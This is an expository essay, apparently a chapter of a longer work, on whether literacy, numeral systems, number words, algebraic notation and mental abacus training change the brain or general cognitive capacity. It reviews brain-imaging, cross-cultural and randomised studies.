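Evolution has had no time to produce a part of the brain for reading, because writing is a recent invention and for most of its history few people could read. As late as 1740, some 60% of people in France could not. Yet in people who can read, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words. This region doesn't depend on an alphabet. *A universal reading network and its modulation by writing system*, a brain-imaging study of French and Chinese children, found largely the same reading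 regions in both groups.

The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this with his neuronal recycling hypothesis, which proposes that reading takes over a piece of visual cortex that evolved for recognising other things and happens to suit the new task. According to *Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014), this piece is suitable because it favours the centre of gaze, lies where the visual system becomes better at recognising a shape despite changes in its appearance, and connects directly to the language areas. Since the tissue already had other functions, the hypothesis also raises the possibility that learning to read weakens some of them.

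In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) studied 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had never gone to school as children but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school. Comparing these groups helped separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, which most earlier imaging studies had not done. The team measured each person's reading speed and used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, while they looked at pictures and text and listened to speech.

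The faster people read, the more strongly the word area responded to writing. In readers, written sentences also activated almost the whole left-hemisphere network that processes spoken language. A region that helps analyse the sounds of speech, just behind the primary hearing area, responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people, but did not respond to written sentences at all. Readers also activated the word area when deciding whether a word they heard was real, as if they were recalling its spelling. Their early visual areas responded more strongly than those of illiterate people to a horizontal strip of checkerboard, which covered the part of the visual field where a line of Portuguese text would fall, but not to a vertical strip.

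Nearly all these effects appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. The word area's response rose steeply between illiterate people and late readers and then levelled off, so it was nearly the same in mediocre and very good readers.

These measurements record activity, and more activity doesn't always mean better performance. Dehaene and his colleagues took weaker responses to speech in some regions of good readers' brains as a sign that they understood speech more easily, and stronger responses in others as a sign of improved processing. Both interpretations may be right, but the scans alone cannot confirm either. The illiterate group was also small. The findings on speech have some independent support because they fit the Portuguese and Chinese experiments, in which people who knew an alphabet performed better.

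*Why did humans surpass all other primates?*, a review of brain evolution and culture, also reports some evidence of physical change. In one study, people who had learned to read as adults had more grey matter in several regions than illiterate people did. Some of the participants were former Colombian guerrillas, according to Huettig and Mishra. More grey matter need not mean more neurons. The review team counted neurons in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found no difference between men with little schooling and men with eight years or more.

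### Do readers pay for it with faces?

Dehaene's team found signs that learning to read slightly weakens the response to faces in part of the visual cortex. At the word area, illiterate people responded more strongly to faces than literate people of a similar social background. The spot most responsive to faces was just as active in readers, and the weakening appeared only in the cortex some distance around it. Across all 63 participants, the decline with reading speed did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. It showed up mainly in people who had learned to read as children, when the visual cortex is more malleable. The team suggested that people's ability to perceive faces might suffer in proportion to their reading skill, but left this for later research to test.

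Studies of that ability have given mixed results. Ventura reports that literate people process faces less holistically than illiterate people, relying more on individual features. By contrast, *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* found that literacy strengthened the face-inversion effect, the greater difficulty people have recognising upside-down faces. Psychologists usually take a strong inversion effect as a sign of processing the relations between features, which is close to the opposite of what Ventura describes.

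The clearest evidence against a loss comes from a study in India by Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*. They scanned a larger sample, from people who could not read at all to highly literate ones. Literacy strengthened responses in early visual areas, as in the 2010 study, but did not reduce the extent of the response to faces or other pictures. Patterns of activity for text and for faces were more alike in readers. The researchers concluded that reading reuses existing visual mechanisms, as Dehaene proposed, without driving out the older uses. Falk Huettig, one of the team, said in a Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics press release that the word area is "overlaid upon" its neighbours and still responds to other things.

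This study compared people who already differed in literacy, so it shares a weakness with the 2010 one. In a related Indian project, researchers taught people to read. Scientific American's *For the Illiterate Adult, Learning to Read Produces Enormous Brain Changes* reports that they taught 21 women aged about thirty from near Lucknow, most of whom could not read a word of Hindi, and compared them with nine others. After six months the women read at about the level of a child finishing the first year of school. The scientific report, *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, found that activity in parts of the thalamus and brainstem, deep structures that help direct the eyes and attention, had become more closely synchronised with activity in the visual cortex. Women who learned more letters tended to show a larger change (a correlation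 of 0.40). Because the researchers scanned the same people before and after, this is better evidence that reading causes changes in the brain, though it does not address the dispute about faces.

Two studies of children examined whether the visual cortex becomes more responsive to words at the expense of faces or objects. In *The emergence of the visual word form* (2018), Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first school year. The areas already devoted to faces, houses and other categories changed very little. In a later experiment, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, researchers randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or in spoken language. The two kinds of lesson changed the visual cortex differently, but without a clear trade-off between words and faces or objects.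 Random assignment makes this the best test of cause, but the children were only starting to read, and a trade-off could still emerge over years of practice.

*Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* reports a test of whether learning to read makes people worse at recognising things. Among 97 adults from the same social background, those who had learned to read were better at recognising objects, after adjusting for general cognitive ability and familiarity with taking tests. Most of the evidence now suggests that reading reuses visual cortex with little or no harm to face recognition. The smaller response that Dehaene's team measured may be real without making anyone worse at telling people apart.

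### Specific gains and general capacity

The changes that researchers have established are lasting, and some operate even when no text is present. A reader who hears a word can break it into its sounds, and the word area of her brain may respond to it. Norman's list-maker gains less than this from a list. Critics of the tool precedent therefore can't say that writing leaves the brain unchanged.

The changes are also narrow and depend on the script. Readers of characters did not learn to split syllables. Readers of the Latin alphabet have to overcome the habit of treating a shape and its mirror image as the same, so that they can tell "b" from "d". *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, an editorial, suggests that literacy may change only the aspects of vision that interfere with reading. It cites a large study of children in which learning to read had no effect on general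 tests of visual skill.

Some claims that learning to read has wider effects have not held up. Luria reported that illiterate Uzbek villagers did not see optical illusions, and telegraphed Vygotsky to say so. Huettig and Mishra point out that Luria himself wrote in 1934 that nearly everyone tested saw the illusions. They add that Kurt Koffka, the psychologist who ran those tests, disagreed with Luria about the results. Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues (2021), in *Do illiterates have illusions?*, tested 161 people with different levels of literacy and could not reproduce Luria's finding.

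Other effects reach beyond text. *Literacy-related color-specific deficit in rapid automatized naming* found that literate adults named a series of everyday objects faster than illiterate adults, and that the gap was even larger for colours. Because the literate adults also had more education, the study could not determine how much of the difference came from reading. Huettig and Mishra doubt that anyone can fully separate the effects of reading and education, since even the Vai script needs some teaching. They conclude that reading shapes "general cognitive processing", by which they mean processes other than reading, such as perception and naming, rather than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

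Reading also involves a small feedback loop, in which children who are better at noticing sounds learn to read more easily, and learning to read sharpens that skill further. Read and his colleagues cite an experiment in which training in the skill put children about four months ahead in reading over two years. But the loop makes people better at reading, and the levelling-off that Dehaene's team saw in the word area suggests that at least part of the change is complete early on. Every child also has to learn to read afresh, because parents pass on the practice of reading but not their altered cortex.

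None of these studies shows a gain in general capacity. The study of 97 adults could not have found one, because it adjusted for cognitive ability, which would have removed any gain that came from learning to read. A proper test would randomly assign illiterate adults to reading lessons or to equally demanding lessons without reading, and then give both groups reasoning problems that neither had practised.

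## Number words, numerals and algebraic notation

Learning to read takes years and changes the reader's brain. A different way of writing numbers can help someone at once. Asked to multiply LXXIII by XXVII, most people today would begin by rewriting the problem as 73 × 27. The numbers are the same and so is the person, but the problem is now much easier. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, open with this pair of sums and call the difference a representational effect. (Norman is the cognitive scientist who introduced the term "cognitive artifact".)

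### Multiplying 73 by 27 twice

To multiply 73 by 27 in Hindu-Arabic numerals, the digits 0 to 9, a person starts with 7 × 3 = 21. She writes the 1, carries the 2, and adds it to 7 × 7 = 49 to get 51, so the first row is 511. Then 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 7 = 14 give 146, which she writes one place further left because the 2 stands for 20. Adding 511 and 1,460 gives 1,971.

With Roman numerals she can multiply every symbol in one number by every symbol in the other. LXXIII has six symbols and XXVII has five, so there are 30 products. Multiplying LXXIII by X gives DCCXXX, which she writes twice, once for each X in XXVII. V times L is CCL, V times each X is L, and V times each I is V. Multiplying by each of the two Is gives LXXIII again. She has now written 32 symbols: two Ds, six Cs, five Ls, ten Xs, three Vs and six Is. Starting with the smallest, she exchanges five Is for a V, two Vs for an X,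 five Xs for an L, and so on. After ten exchanges she has MDCCCCLXXI, which is 1,971.

| | Hindu-Arabic | Roman |
|---|---|---|
| Products of two symbols | 4 | 30 |
| Symbols written before the final total | 6 | 32 |
| Work of adding up | 3 additions of digits | 10 exchanges |
| Products to know by heart for numbers below 100 | 36 | 6 |
| Held in mind | one carried digit | only her place in the work |

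The count of products to memorize excludes multiplication by zero or one. The Roman method requires far more writing but less memorization. Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth found a similar trade-off in a 2008 simulation of both kinds of arithmetic. *Learning and understanding numeral systems* (Lengnink and Schlimm, 2010) cites the simulation as showing that Roman numerals have no limitation in principle in basic arithmetic.

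The Romans may never have done long multiplication with their numerals. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, note that there is no direct evidence of how people calculated with Roman numerals. *Ancient Roman teaching methods help modern school children learn maths* (2017), a report on classes at the University of Reading, says that Romans calculated on an abacus or a counting board with dried beans. If so, they needed numerals mainly to record the answers, and long multiplication is an unfair test of Roman numerals.

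### Which steps the page does

Zhang and Norman explain the effect by distinguishing the steps of a calculation that a person can read off the page from those she has to do in her head. They extended the analysis in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995). In a written number such as 73, each digit has a base value, here 7 or 3, and its position shows the power of ten.

Multiplying the 7 in 73 by the 2 in 27 takes five steps:

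1. Find the powers. Both digits are in the tens place, so each has a power of 1.
2. Add the powers to get 2.
3. Find the base values, 7 and 2.
4. Multiply them to get 14.
5. Attach the power, which gives 14 × 10², or 1,400.

A person who writes the digits in the right columns can do steps 1, 2 and 5 without thinking about powers of ten, but she still needs to know what the shapes 7 and 2 mean and what their product is. The ancient Greeks wrote 70 as the letter omicron and 20 as kappa. Neither letter has one part for "seven" or "two" and another for "tens", so a Greek doing the multiplication had to separate them mentally, and all five steps were internal.

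A weakness of Hindu-Arabic digits is that their shapes don't show their values. Three strokes are visibly more than two, but a 7 doesn't look like more than a 4. Egyptian numerals repeated the sign for ten, so the reader could see how many tens there were but had to remember that the sign meant ten. A larger base makes numbers shorter, but its multiplication table is bigger and harder to memorise.

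This analysis counts steps and does not measure how well people perform, which Weiers and colleagues tested directly. They invented three symbols and randomly assigned 204 adults to either an additive system like Roman numerals or a place-value system like ours. Both systems used base three so that familiarity with base ten would not help. Participants watched the first twelve numbers in order sixty times, with no explanation of the rules, and then judged which of two numbers was larger.

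On the numbers they had seen, the additive group was right 89% of the time and the place-value group 81%. On new, larger numbers, they scored 85% and 76%, so both groups had worked out much of the system. A third group, who saw sequences with no system behind them, scored about 53%, barely better than guessing.

Participants in this experiment didn't have to calculate, but Weiers and colleagues describe an earlier one, by Krajcsi and Szabó, in which people did. They learned the rules of two invented systems, one additive and one place-value, and compared and added numbers better in the additive one. Hindu-Arabic numerals therefore seem to be harder to learn at first but worth the effort for long calculations on paper. This may help explain why additive numerals stayed popular in places where people also had a place-value system.

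### Counting without number words

Spoken number words are older and more widespread than numerals, but a few peoples have hardly any. The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have three words for quantity. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon took these to mean roughly "one", "two" and "many". In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues set out spools of thread one at a time, up to ten, and asked six Pirahã adults how many there were. All six called a single spool *hói*. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", and the language has no known way of saying "exactly one".

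Gordon had also found that the Pirahã made mistakes when copying a row of objects, and that the mistakes grew with the number of objects. This raised the possibility that people without number words have no idea of exact quantity. Frank and colleagues repeated the test with fourteen adults, most of those in one village. The experimenter put down some spools, and the participant had to put down the same number of balloons.

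Participants got 54 of 56 trials right when the spools lay in an evenly spaced row in front of them, and 50 of 56 when the spools lay in irregular clumps. They got 24 of 56 right when the row pointed away from them, and the same number when the experimenter hid the row behind a folder. When the experimenter dropped the spools one by one into a cup that participants could not see into, they got 12 of 36 right. Their errors in these harder tasks grew roughly in proportion to the number of spools, as errors in estimates usually do.

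Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand that a match is wrong if it is one spool off, but cannot remember an exact quantity from one place or moment to another. Number words let people do this, because "seven" is easier to remember than the sight of seven spools. Frank and colleagues suspected that Gordon's participants had done worse because his objects, AA batteries on an uneven surface, rolled around. They also conceded that someone can lay one balloon beside each spool without any notion of the total. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that Stanislas Dehaene doubted the study and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised the possibility of experimental bias.

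If this explanation is right, people who have number words should lose their advantage when they cannot use them. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, found that English speakers matched quantities as the Pirahã do when experimenters kept them from counting. A lifetime of counting had apparently not improved their memory for quantities when they couldn't count.

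The Mundurukú, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have words for one to five but use the higher ones loosely. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 of them, with ten French speakers for comparison. When they saw five dots, the Mundurukú used their word for five only 28% of the time, and they also used it for six to nine dots.

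They were good at estimating. Even the youngest group was right about 70% of the time when asked which of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots had more dots. In another test, participants watched two sets of dots go into a can and judged whether the total was more or less than a third set. They were as precise as the French participants.

The Mundurukú and the French differed on exact subtraction, in which participants saw up to eight dots, watched some being removed, and had to say whether none, one or two remained. The French did almost as well with large starting numbers as with small ones, while the Mundurukú got rapidly worse as the starting number grew. Adults who spoke only Mundurukú and had no schooling showed this decline, and the more bilingual and educated participants did only slightly better. American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?* reports that Pica attributed the difference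 to the lack of a counting system and strongly denied that the Mundurukú were cognitively different.

Comparisons between whole peoples leave other explanations open, since the French and the Mundurukú differ in much more than their number words. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that avoids some of this difficulty by comparing Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who speak the same language. Some could count to about 20 and others to 40 or beyond. Both groups did fairly well at simple matching. In harder tasks, those who could count only to about 20 switched from exact matching to estimation once the quantities passed the highest number they knew.

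Da Silva Sinha and colleagues studied speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language, and found twenty number words where linguists had reported five or ten. Twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve Portuguese speakers on non-verbal tasks with quantities up to 20, though the samples were small and some of the Awetý had learned a little arithmetic at local schools.

Some people, however, can remember exact quantities without number words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes an earlier study of Aboriginal children in northern Australia whose languages have no words for large exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne, and relied on spatial strategies that the Melbourne children rarely used.

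### Letters for numbers

Algebraic notation puts more of the reasoning on the page. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi, a mathematician in Baghdad, wrote his problems entirely in words. One is to find a square that, added to ten of its roots, makes 39. He halves the ten, multiplies the 5 by itself, adds the 25 to 39, takes the root of 64, and subtracts 5. The root is 3 and the square is 9.

A pupil today writes x² + 10x = 39, adds 25 to both sides, and gets (x + 5)² = 64. The arithmetic is the same, but with symbols the pupil can see why 25 is the right number to add, because it turns the left-hand side into a square. In the late sixteenth century the French mathematician François Viète began to use letters for the given numbers as well as the unknown ones. In modern symbols, x² + bx = c has the solution x = √(c + b²/4) − b/2, which gives a positive root for every equation of this form that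 has one.

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead claimed that good notation spares the brain unnecessary work, leaves it free for harder problems, and "in effect increases the mental power of the race". He compared deliberate thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments.

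Whitehead's claim fits Zhang and Norman's analysis, in which position handles three of the five steps. His example was weaker, because he wrote that multiplication had been difficult before Hindu-Arabic numerals arrived, but the Roman method above is mostly long and dull. His words "in effect" also matter, because notation leaves a person more attention for a hard problem as long as it is doing part of the work, which improves performance with the tool. To show that notation increases general capacity, he would have needed evidence that people also get better at problems where it doesn't help, and he offered none.

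In his 1979 lecture "Notation as a Tool of Thought", Kenneth Iverson, the Canadian computer scientist who created the programming language APL, built on Whitehead's claim. He admired mathematical notation but complained that its meaning varies with the author and the topic. Programming languages are precise enough for a machine to run programs written in them, but he thought most were poor aids to thinking. He wanted one notation that was both precise enough to run and a good aid to thinking.

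Iverson wanted notation to be suggestive, meaning that an expression for one problem should hint at expressions for others. In APL, +/ means "put a plus between all the numbers in this list", which gives their sum. Anyone who knows this can guess that ×/ gives the product. He also valued brevity and the ability to hide detail.

Iverson supported his case for APL with worked examples, so how much the notation helps an ordinary user remains a matter of judgement. Its unusual symbols also take time to learn. But APL grew out of earlier mathematical notation, so it is a small example of a tool that helped someone produce a better tool. Computers can execute APL, so they can also do the fourth of Zhang and Norman's steps, the multiplication that a person with paper has to do from memory.

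### Did Newton's dots hold Britain back?

If good notation speeds up mathematics, bad notation should slow it down. The usual example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed independently. Newton marked a rate of change with a dot over a letter, as in ẏ, and Leibniz wrote dy/dx. According to a familiar story, British mathematicians kept using the dots out of loyalty to Newton and fell a century behind continental Europe.

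Leibniz's notation has an advantage over Newton's because it names the variable that is changing. If y depends on u, and u depends on x, then dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx, as if the du cancelled. Newton's dots can express this rule too, as ẏ/ẋ = ẏ/u̇ × u̇/ẋ. But they become awkward when a quantity depends on several things. Temperature, for example, depends on place and time, and a dot doesn't show which of the two is changing. Continental mathematicians used equations for such quantities in much of their eighteenth-century work on mechanics.

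But British mathematicians did important work with Newton's dots, and students still learn results that Brook Taylor published in 1715 and Colin Maclaurin in 1742. Continental success did not depend on Leibniz's symbols either, since Joseph-Louis Lagrange, one of the leading mathematicians of the century, replaced them with small dashes, as in f′(x), in a 1797 book.

Niccolò Guicciardini's *The Development of Newtonian Calculus in Britain 1700–1800* (1989) describes considerable British research on calculus and a reform that began in several places, including Scotland and the military schools. Charles Babbage and other Cambridge students founded the Analytical Society in 1812 to promote Leibniz's notation, and some of its members later translated a French textbook. They introduced the new symbols and the new methods together, so we cannot tell from the later recovery how much the symbols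 contributed. Luria had the same difficulty separating literacy from schooling. Newton's dots may have made some problems harder, but there is little reason to think they were the main cause of the British lag.

### When the paper is gone

Someone who has learned long multiplication still knows the multiplication table and the order of the steps when she works without paper, as in the earlier example of 347 × 268. But she has to do in her head the three steps that the position of the digits took care of, which uses memory she needs for the partial results. Abacus users get further in mental calculation by picturing the beads.

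Number words are more portable. A person who has counted seven spools can report the number an hour later without carrying anything, so in that sense the tool is in her head. It is still a tool, though, since English speakers do no better than the Pirahã when they cannot count.

The underlying sense of quantity seems to change little. Pica and colleagues estimated the smallest difference between two sets that people could notice, as a fraction of the set's size. It was 0.17 for the Mundurukú and 0.12 for the French, a gap the researchers called marginal.

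Schooling seems to change how people picture numbers. In *Log or linear?* (2008), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues asked people to place numbers on a line. The Mundurukú spread the small numbers out and squeezed the large ones together, putting about 3 or 4 in the middle of a line from 1 to 10. Western adults spaced written and spoken numbers evenly, but when they saw or heard larger quantities in conditions that discouraged counting, they also squeezed the large ones together.

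## Mental abacus: a tool taken into the head

Many children in Japan, China, India and Singapore learn to calculate on an abacus, and then learn to do it without one by imagining that they are moving the beads. Children as young as ten have become good enough at this to win international mental arithmetic contests.

These children clearly retain a skill. It is harder to tell whether they also gain general capacity. Hundreds of hours spent holding an imagined abacus steady might strengthen the memory that holds it, which would help with many other tasks. Researchers have tested this with randomised trials, which Scribner and Cole could not run among the Vai.

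### Adding 268 to 347 on the beads

The Japanese abacus, or soroban, has a row of columns with a beam across them. Each column has one bead above the beam, worth five, and four beads below it, each worth one. A bead counts only when the user has pushed it against the beam. The rightmost column holds ones, the next holds tens, and the one after that holds hundreds. To show 7, the user pulls down the upper bead and pushes up two lower beads. The beads in a column add up like the symbols in VII, and the column's position gives the power of ten, as in Hindu-Arabic numerals.

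Suppose a user has set the beads to 347 and wants to add 268. She works from left to right:

1. She has to add 2 to the hundreds column, which shows 3. Only one lower bead is still free, so she can't push up two. But 2 is 5 minus 3, so she pulls down the upper bead and drops the three lower ones. The column now shows 5.
2. She has to add 6 to the tens column, which shows 4. Since 6 is 10 minus 4, she drops the four lower beads and pushes up one bead in the hundreds column. The hundreds now show 6 and the tens show 0.
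3. She has to add 8 to the ones column, which shows 7. Since 8 is 10 minus 2, she drops the two lower beads and pushes up one bead in the tens column. The abacus shows 615.

She only needed to know the seven pairs of numbers that add up to 5 or 10, whereas someone adding on paper has to know 45 sums of two digits, such as 7 + 8 = 15. She also didn't have to remember any carried digits, because she put each carry onto the beads at once. But the beads show only the running total. By the end 347 has disappeared, so she can't look back for a mistake as she could on paper.

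### The picture in the head

Learners start with a real abacus. They then imagine one while moving their fingers in the air as if touching the beads, and eventually rely on the image alone, as Petrova (2026) explains in the news report *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills*.

Users who say they see beads might still be doing ordinary mental arithmetic very fast. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner investigated this with children in India. Ordinary mental arithmetic depends heavily on words, so untrained college students calculate much worse if they have to speak at the same time. Speaking disturbed the abacus users less, but they did much worse when they had to do something else with their hands. A Japanese team had reported a similar pattern in 1977.

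Occupying their hands bothered the abacus users more, which makes sense if they were working on an image with the movements they had learned on a real abacus. Practice alone doesn't explain this, though it might explain why talking bothered them less, since anyone who has done thousands of sums needs less attention for each. Brain imaging also suggests that they use an image, because mental abacus activates regions associated with vision and spatial memory, while ordinary arithmetic draws on regions that process language.

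Users seem able to hold only three or four columns of the imagined abacus in mind at a time. Frank and Barner concluded that people store the abacus as a series of separate columns, each of which takes up one place in visual working memory. Other research on vision suggests that people can keep track of only about four objects at once. A wooden abacus with nine columns can show any number up to 999,999,999, so users lose much of that range when they work from the image alone.

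Within that limit, the method uses very little memory because the picture holds only the running total. Adding a tenth three-digit number takes no more memory than adding the second. The method also lets people keep an exact number in mind without saying it to themselves. A trained abacus user might therefore match quantities better than the English speakers whom experimenters kept from counting, though she would have learned number words before the abacus.

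### Three years in a school in Gujarat

Mental abacus might expand people's visual memory, or it might only make good use of the memory they already have. Studies of experts can't separate these explanations, because people with unusually good visual memories may be more likely to take up the technique and keep practicing it. Barner, Alvarez and colleagues therefore assigned children to the training at random in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016).

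The study involved 204 children, aged five to seven, at a charitable school for low-income families in Vadodara, in Gujarat, India. All the children had the school's normal mathematics lessons. For three years, 100 of them also had three hours a week of abacus teaching, mostly with a real abacus in the first year and increasingly with an imagined one afterwards. The other 104 spent the same three hours on extra work from a standard mathematics textbook series, which included practice in quick mental calculation. About nine in ten children stayed to the end.

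After three years the abacus group was 0.60 standard deviations ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test. If scores follow a bell curve, the average abacus pupil did better than about 73% of the control group. The lead was smaller on a test of place value (0.28) and on standardised tests of calculation (0.24) and arithmetic speed (0.13). After adjusting for each child's starting level, the researchers found that the abacus group made reliably faster progress only on the arithmetic and calculation tests. The advantage began to appear after the first year, before the children had done much mental abacus work, so part of it probably came from using the real abacus.

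The researchers also tested abilities that abacus training might have strengthened:

| Test | Difference after three years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar patterns | −0.14 |
| Mentally rotating shapes and letters | −0.06 |
| Spatial working memory | +0.05 |
| Verbal working memory | +0.26 |

A positive number means that the abacus group did better. None of these differences was statistically reliable in the final year. The abacus group's working memory grew faster in the first year, while the children were still learning on the real abacus, but the lead did not last. Barner and colleagues concluded that the training had improved arithmetic without changing basic cognitive abilities. A small change is still possible, because the margin of error for spatial working memory runs from −0.24 to +0.34.

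Children who started with better spatial memory gained more from the abacus training. In the memory test, children watched circles light up one after another in a grid and judged whether a second sequence lit up the same places. The researchers split the children at the median of their scores from before the training. The lower half had remembered 1.9 places on average and the upper half 3.7. In the upper half, abacus pupils made much more progress in arithmetic than the control group, who had extra textbook lessons. In the lower half, they did no better than the control group. Verbal memory at the start made no such difference. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that the training worked, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. But it fits what Frank and Barner found, since a child who can hold only two places in mind will struggle to picture three columns.

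A chance imbalance also weakened the experiment somewhat. Despite random assignment, the abacus group was ahead on two of the four mathematics tests before training began. Barner and colleagues adjusted for this and pointed out that the head start could have hidden part of the benefit, or exaggerated it if the abacus group contained quicker learners. They advised caution about the size of the gains until someone repeated the study.

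### One year in an American school

*A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (2018) describes a later trial by members of the same team, with six- to eight-year-olds at a state school in the north-eastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes either to replace three of their five weekly mathematics lessons with abacus teaching or to keep all five of their usual lessons. The analysis covered 164 children.

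After a year, the abacus classes were no better at arithmetic than the others. They gained slightly more in understanding place value, but with the two year groups combined the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the older children, the abacus pupils scored significantly higher on place value at the end of the year, but the researchers had not planned this comparison and did not adjust it for starting scores. They found no gain in spatial working memory or reasoning. Only about a fifth of the younger children could read a multi-digit number off an abacus by the end of the year, so most of them had hardly learned to use the tool whose effects the trial was meant to measure.

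One year of training covers little beyond the physical abacus, so the result is a poor test of what long training can do. It is more useful as evidence about teaching the method in schools, where the abacus pupils did not fall behind despite giving up more than half of their normal mathematics lessons. However, their teachers found the method difficult and needed extra visits from the company that supplied it.

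### Studies that claim more

Several studies have reported that abacus training improves memory or attention. The American team reviewed two of them. In one, about 18 adults trained for ninety minutes a day for twenty days and became better than an untrained group at remembering strings of digits, but not letters. The other followed 70 seven-year-olds for three years. The abacus group did better than the control group on some cognitive tests. If the training had caused this lead, it should have grown during the training, but it did not do so reliably.

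Petrova reports a larger and more recent study by Fan Liu, Xuelian Ge and colleagues, *Enhancing children's arithmetic skills through abacus learning*, published in *Learning and Individual Differences*. They tested 441 pupils in the first five years of primary school in Qiqihar, in north-eastern China. About half had two hours of abacus lessons a week. The abacus pupils were better at arithmetic in every year, including first-graders who had been learning for only three months. They also did better on tests of short-term memory and attention, mainly in the fourth and fifth years. The researchers suggested that these wider benefits take several years of practice to appear.

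That interpretation is possible, but the study's design can't establish it. Liu and colleagues compared different children in each year instead of following the same ones, and they had no scores from before the training. They also compared existing classes, so a good teacher or stronger pupils to begin with could have produced some of the difference. Their statistical analysis found that memory and attention partly explained the older pupils' lead in arithmetic, but this doesn't solve the problem, because stronger pupils would be better at all three whether or not they had used an abacus.

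Some of the tests were also close to what abacus pupils practise. In one attention test, children scanned hundreds of numbers and crossed out particular digits. In one memory test, they repeated a sequence of flashing squares on a grid, which resembles remembering where beads are. Improvement on these tests would still be transfer, but to tasks similar to the training.

Another Chinese project followed children from the second to the fifth year of school. According to Zhejiang University, the abacus and control groups had similar cognitive abilities and received the same amount of extra teaching. The abacus pupils improved faster in mathematics, but some gained much more than others. *Long-term abacus training gains in children* (2024) links these differences to the anatomy and connections of the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain important for memory. Like the Gujarat trial, this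 suggests that the benefit depends on the child's brain before training.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dedifferentiation and Transfer in Executive Function and Math Ability*, make a bolder claim about five years of abacus training. Executive function, the ability to control attention, hold information in mind and switch between tasks, normally becomes less closely correlated with mathematical ability as children grow. "Dedifferentiation" means that the correlation strengthens again, which would not by itself show that either ability had improved. Two of the team, Tianyong Xu and Feiyan Chen, also worked on the Qiqihar study, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence of wider benefits.

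In a randomised trial, 343 vocational students, aged nearly eighteen on average, received 52 hours of abacus training, other cognitive training or English lessons. Abacus training improved calculation and spatial ability more than English lessons did, and calculation and processing speed more than the other cognitive training did. It had no general effect on abilities that involve neither numbers nor space. The likeliest conclusion is that mental abacus sometimes improves closely related skills, but that no well-controlled trial has yet shown that it improves thinking in general.

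### Training working memory directly

Abacus lessons exercise working memory only incidentally. If a programme enlarged it directly, and people then reasoned better about new problems, their general capacity would have increased. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children’s Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case.

Researchers studied 572 first-graders in Mainz, Germany. In 15 randomly chosen classes, the children spent about half an hour of each school day for five weeks on a computer program called Cogmed, which gives memory tasks that become harder as the user improves. The other 16 classes had their normal lessons, mostly German and mathematics. The researchers tested all the children before the training, about a month after it, and again after six months and a year.

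The trained children remembered spatial information better in all three later tests, by 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations, on tasks different from those in the program. On Raven's matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern, they had no significant advantage after a month but were 0.24 standard deviations ahead after six months and after a year. That would be nearly four points on an IQ scale. After a year they were also better at geometry (0.38) and at holding back an automatic response (0.33). Their arithmetic had not improved, but the missed lessons had not made it worse.

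Three years later, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the Gymnasium, the academic type of German secondary school. That is about half the gap between children of mothers with and without a university degree. The figure comes from a survey of 393 of the 572 children, with similar dropout in both groups.

These are striking effects for 25 lessons. Whether the gain on Raven's matrices is statistically significant depends on how strictly one corrects for the number of outcomes tested, since some will look significant by luck. The gain was significant under the correction that Berger and colleagues preferred, which treats reasoning separately from school subjects and self-control, but not when they grouped all these outcomes together. They also acknowledged that the trained classes had used computers and received extra attention from a research assistant, and that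 either might have helped.

Normal lessons were the right comparison for a school deciding how to use its time. To find out whether larger working memory causes better reasoning, researchers would also want a third group that used an equally novel computer program without the memory training.

Reviews of the wider research disagree. Berger and colleagues cite one meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, as evidence for gains in reasoning (Jacky Au and colleagues, 2015) and another as evidence against them (Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme, 2016). They say the earlier research had led them to expect smaller effects than they found. Barner and colleagues take this research to show that people readily improve on the memory tasks they practise but rarely on anything very different.

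Berger and colleagues answered that most studies stop testing after a few months, before wider benefits have had time to develop. A child with better working memory may follow lessons more easily, learn more and so be better prepared for the next ones. The growing lead in geometry, from 0.17 to 0.24 to 0.38, is consistent with this feedback loop within one child, but the lead in reasoning was the same after a year as after six months.

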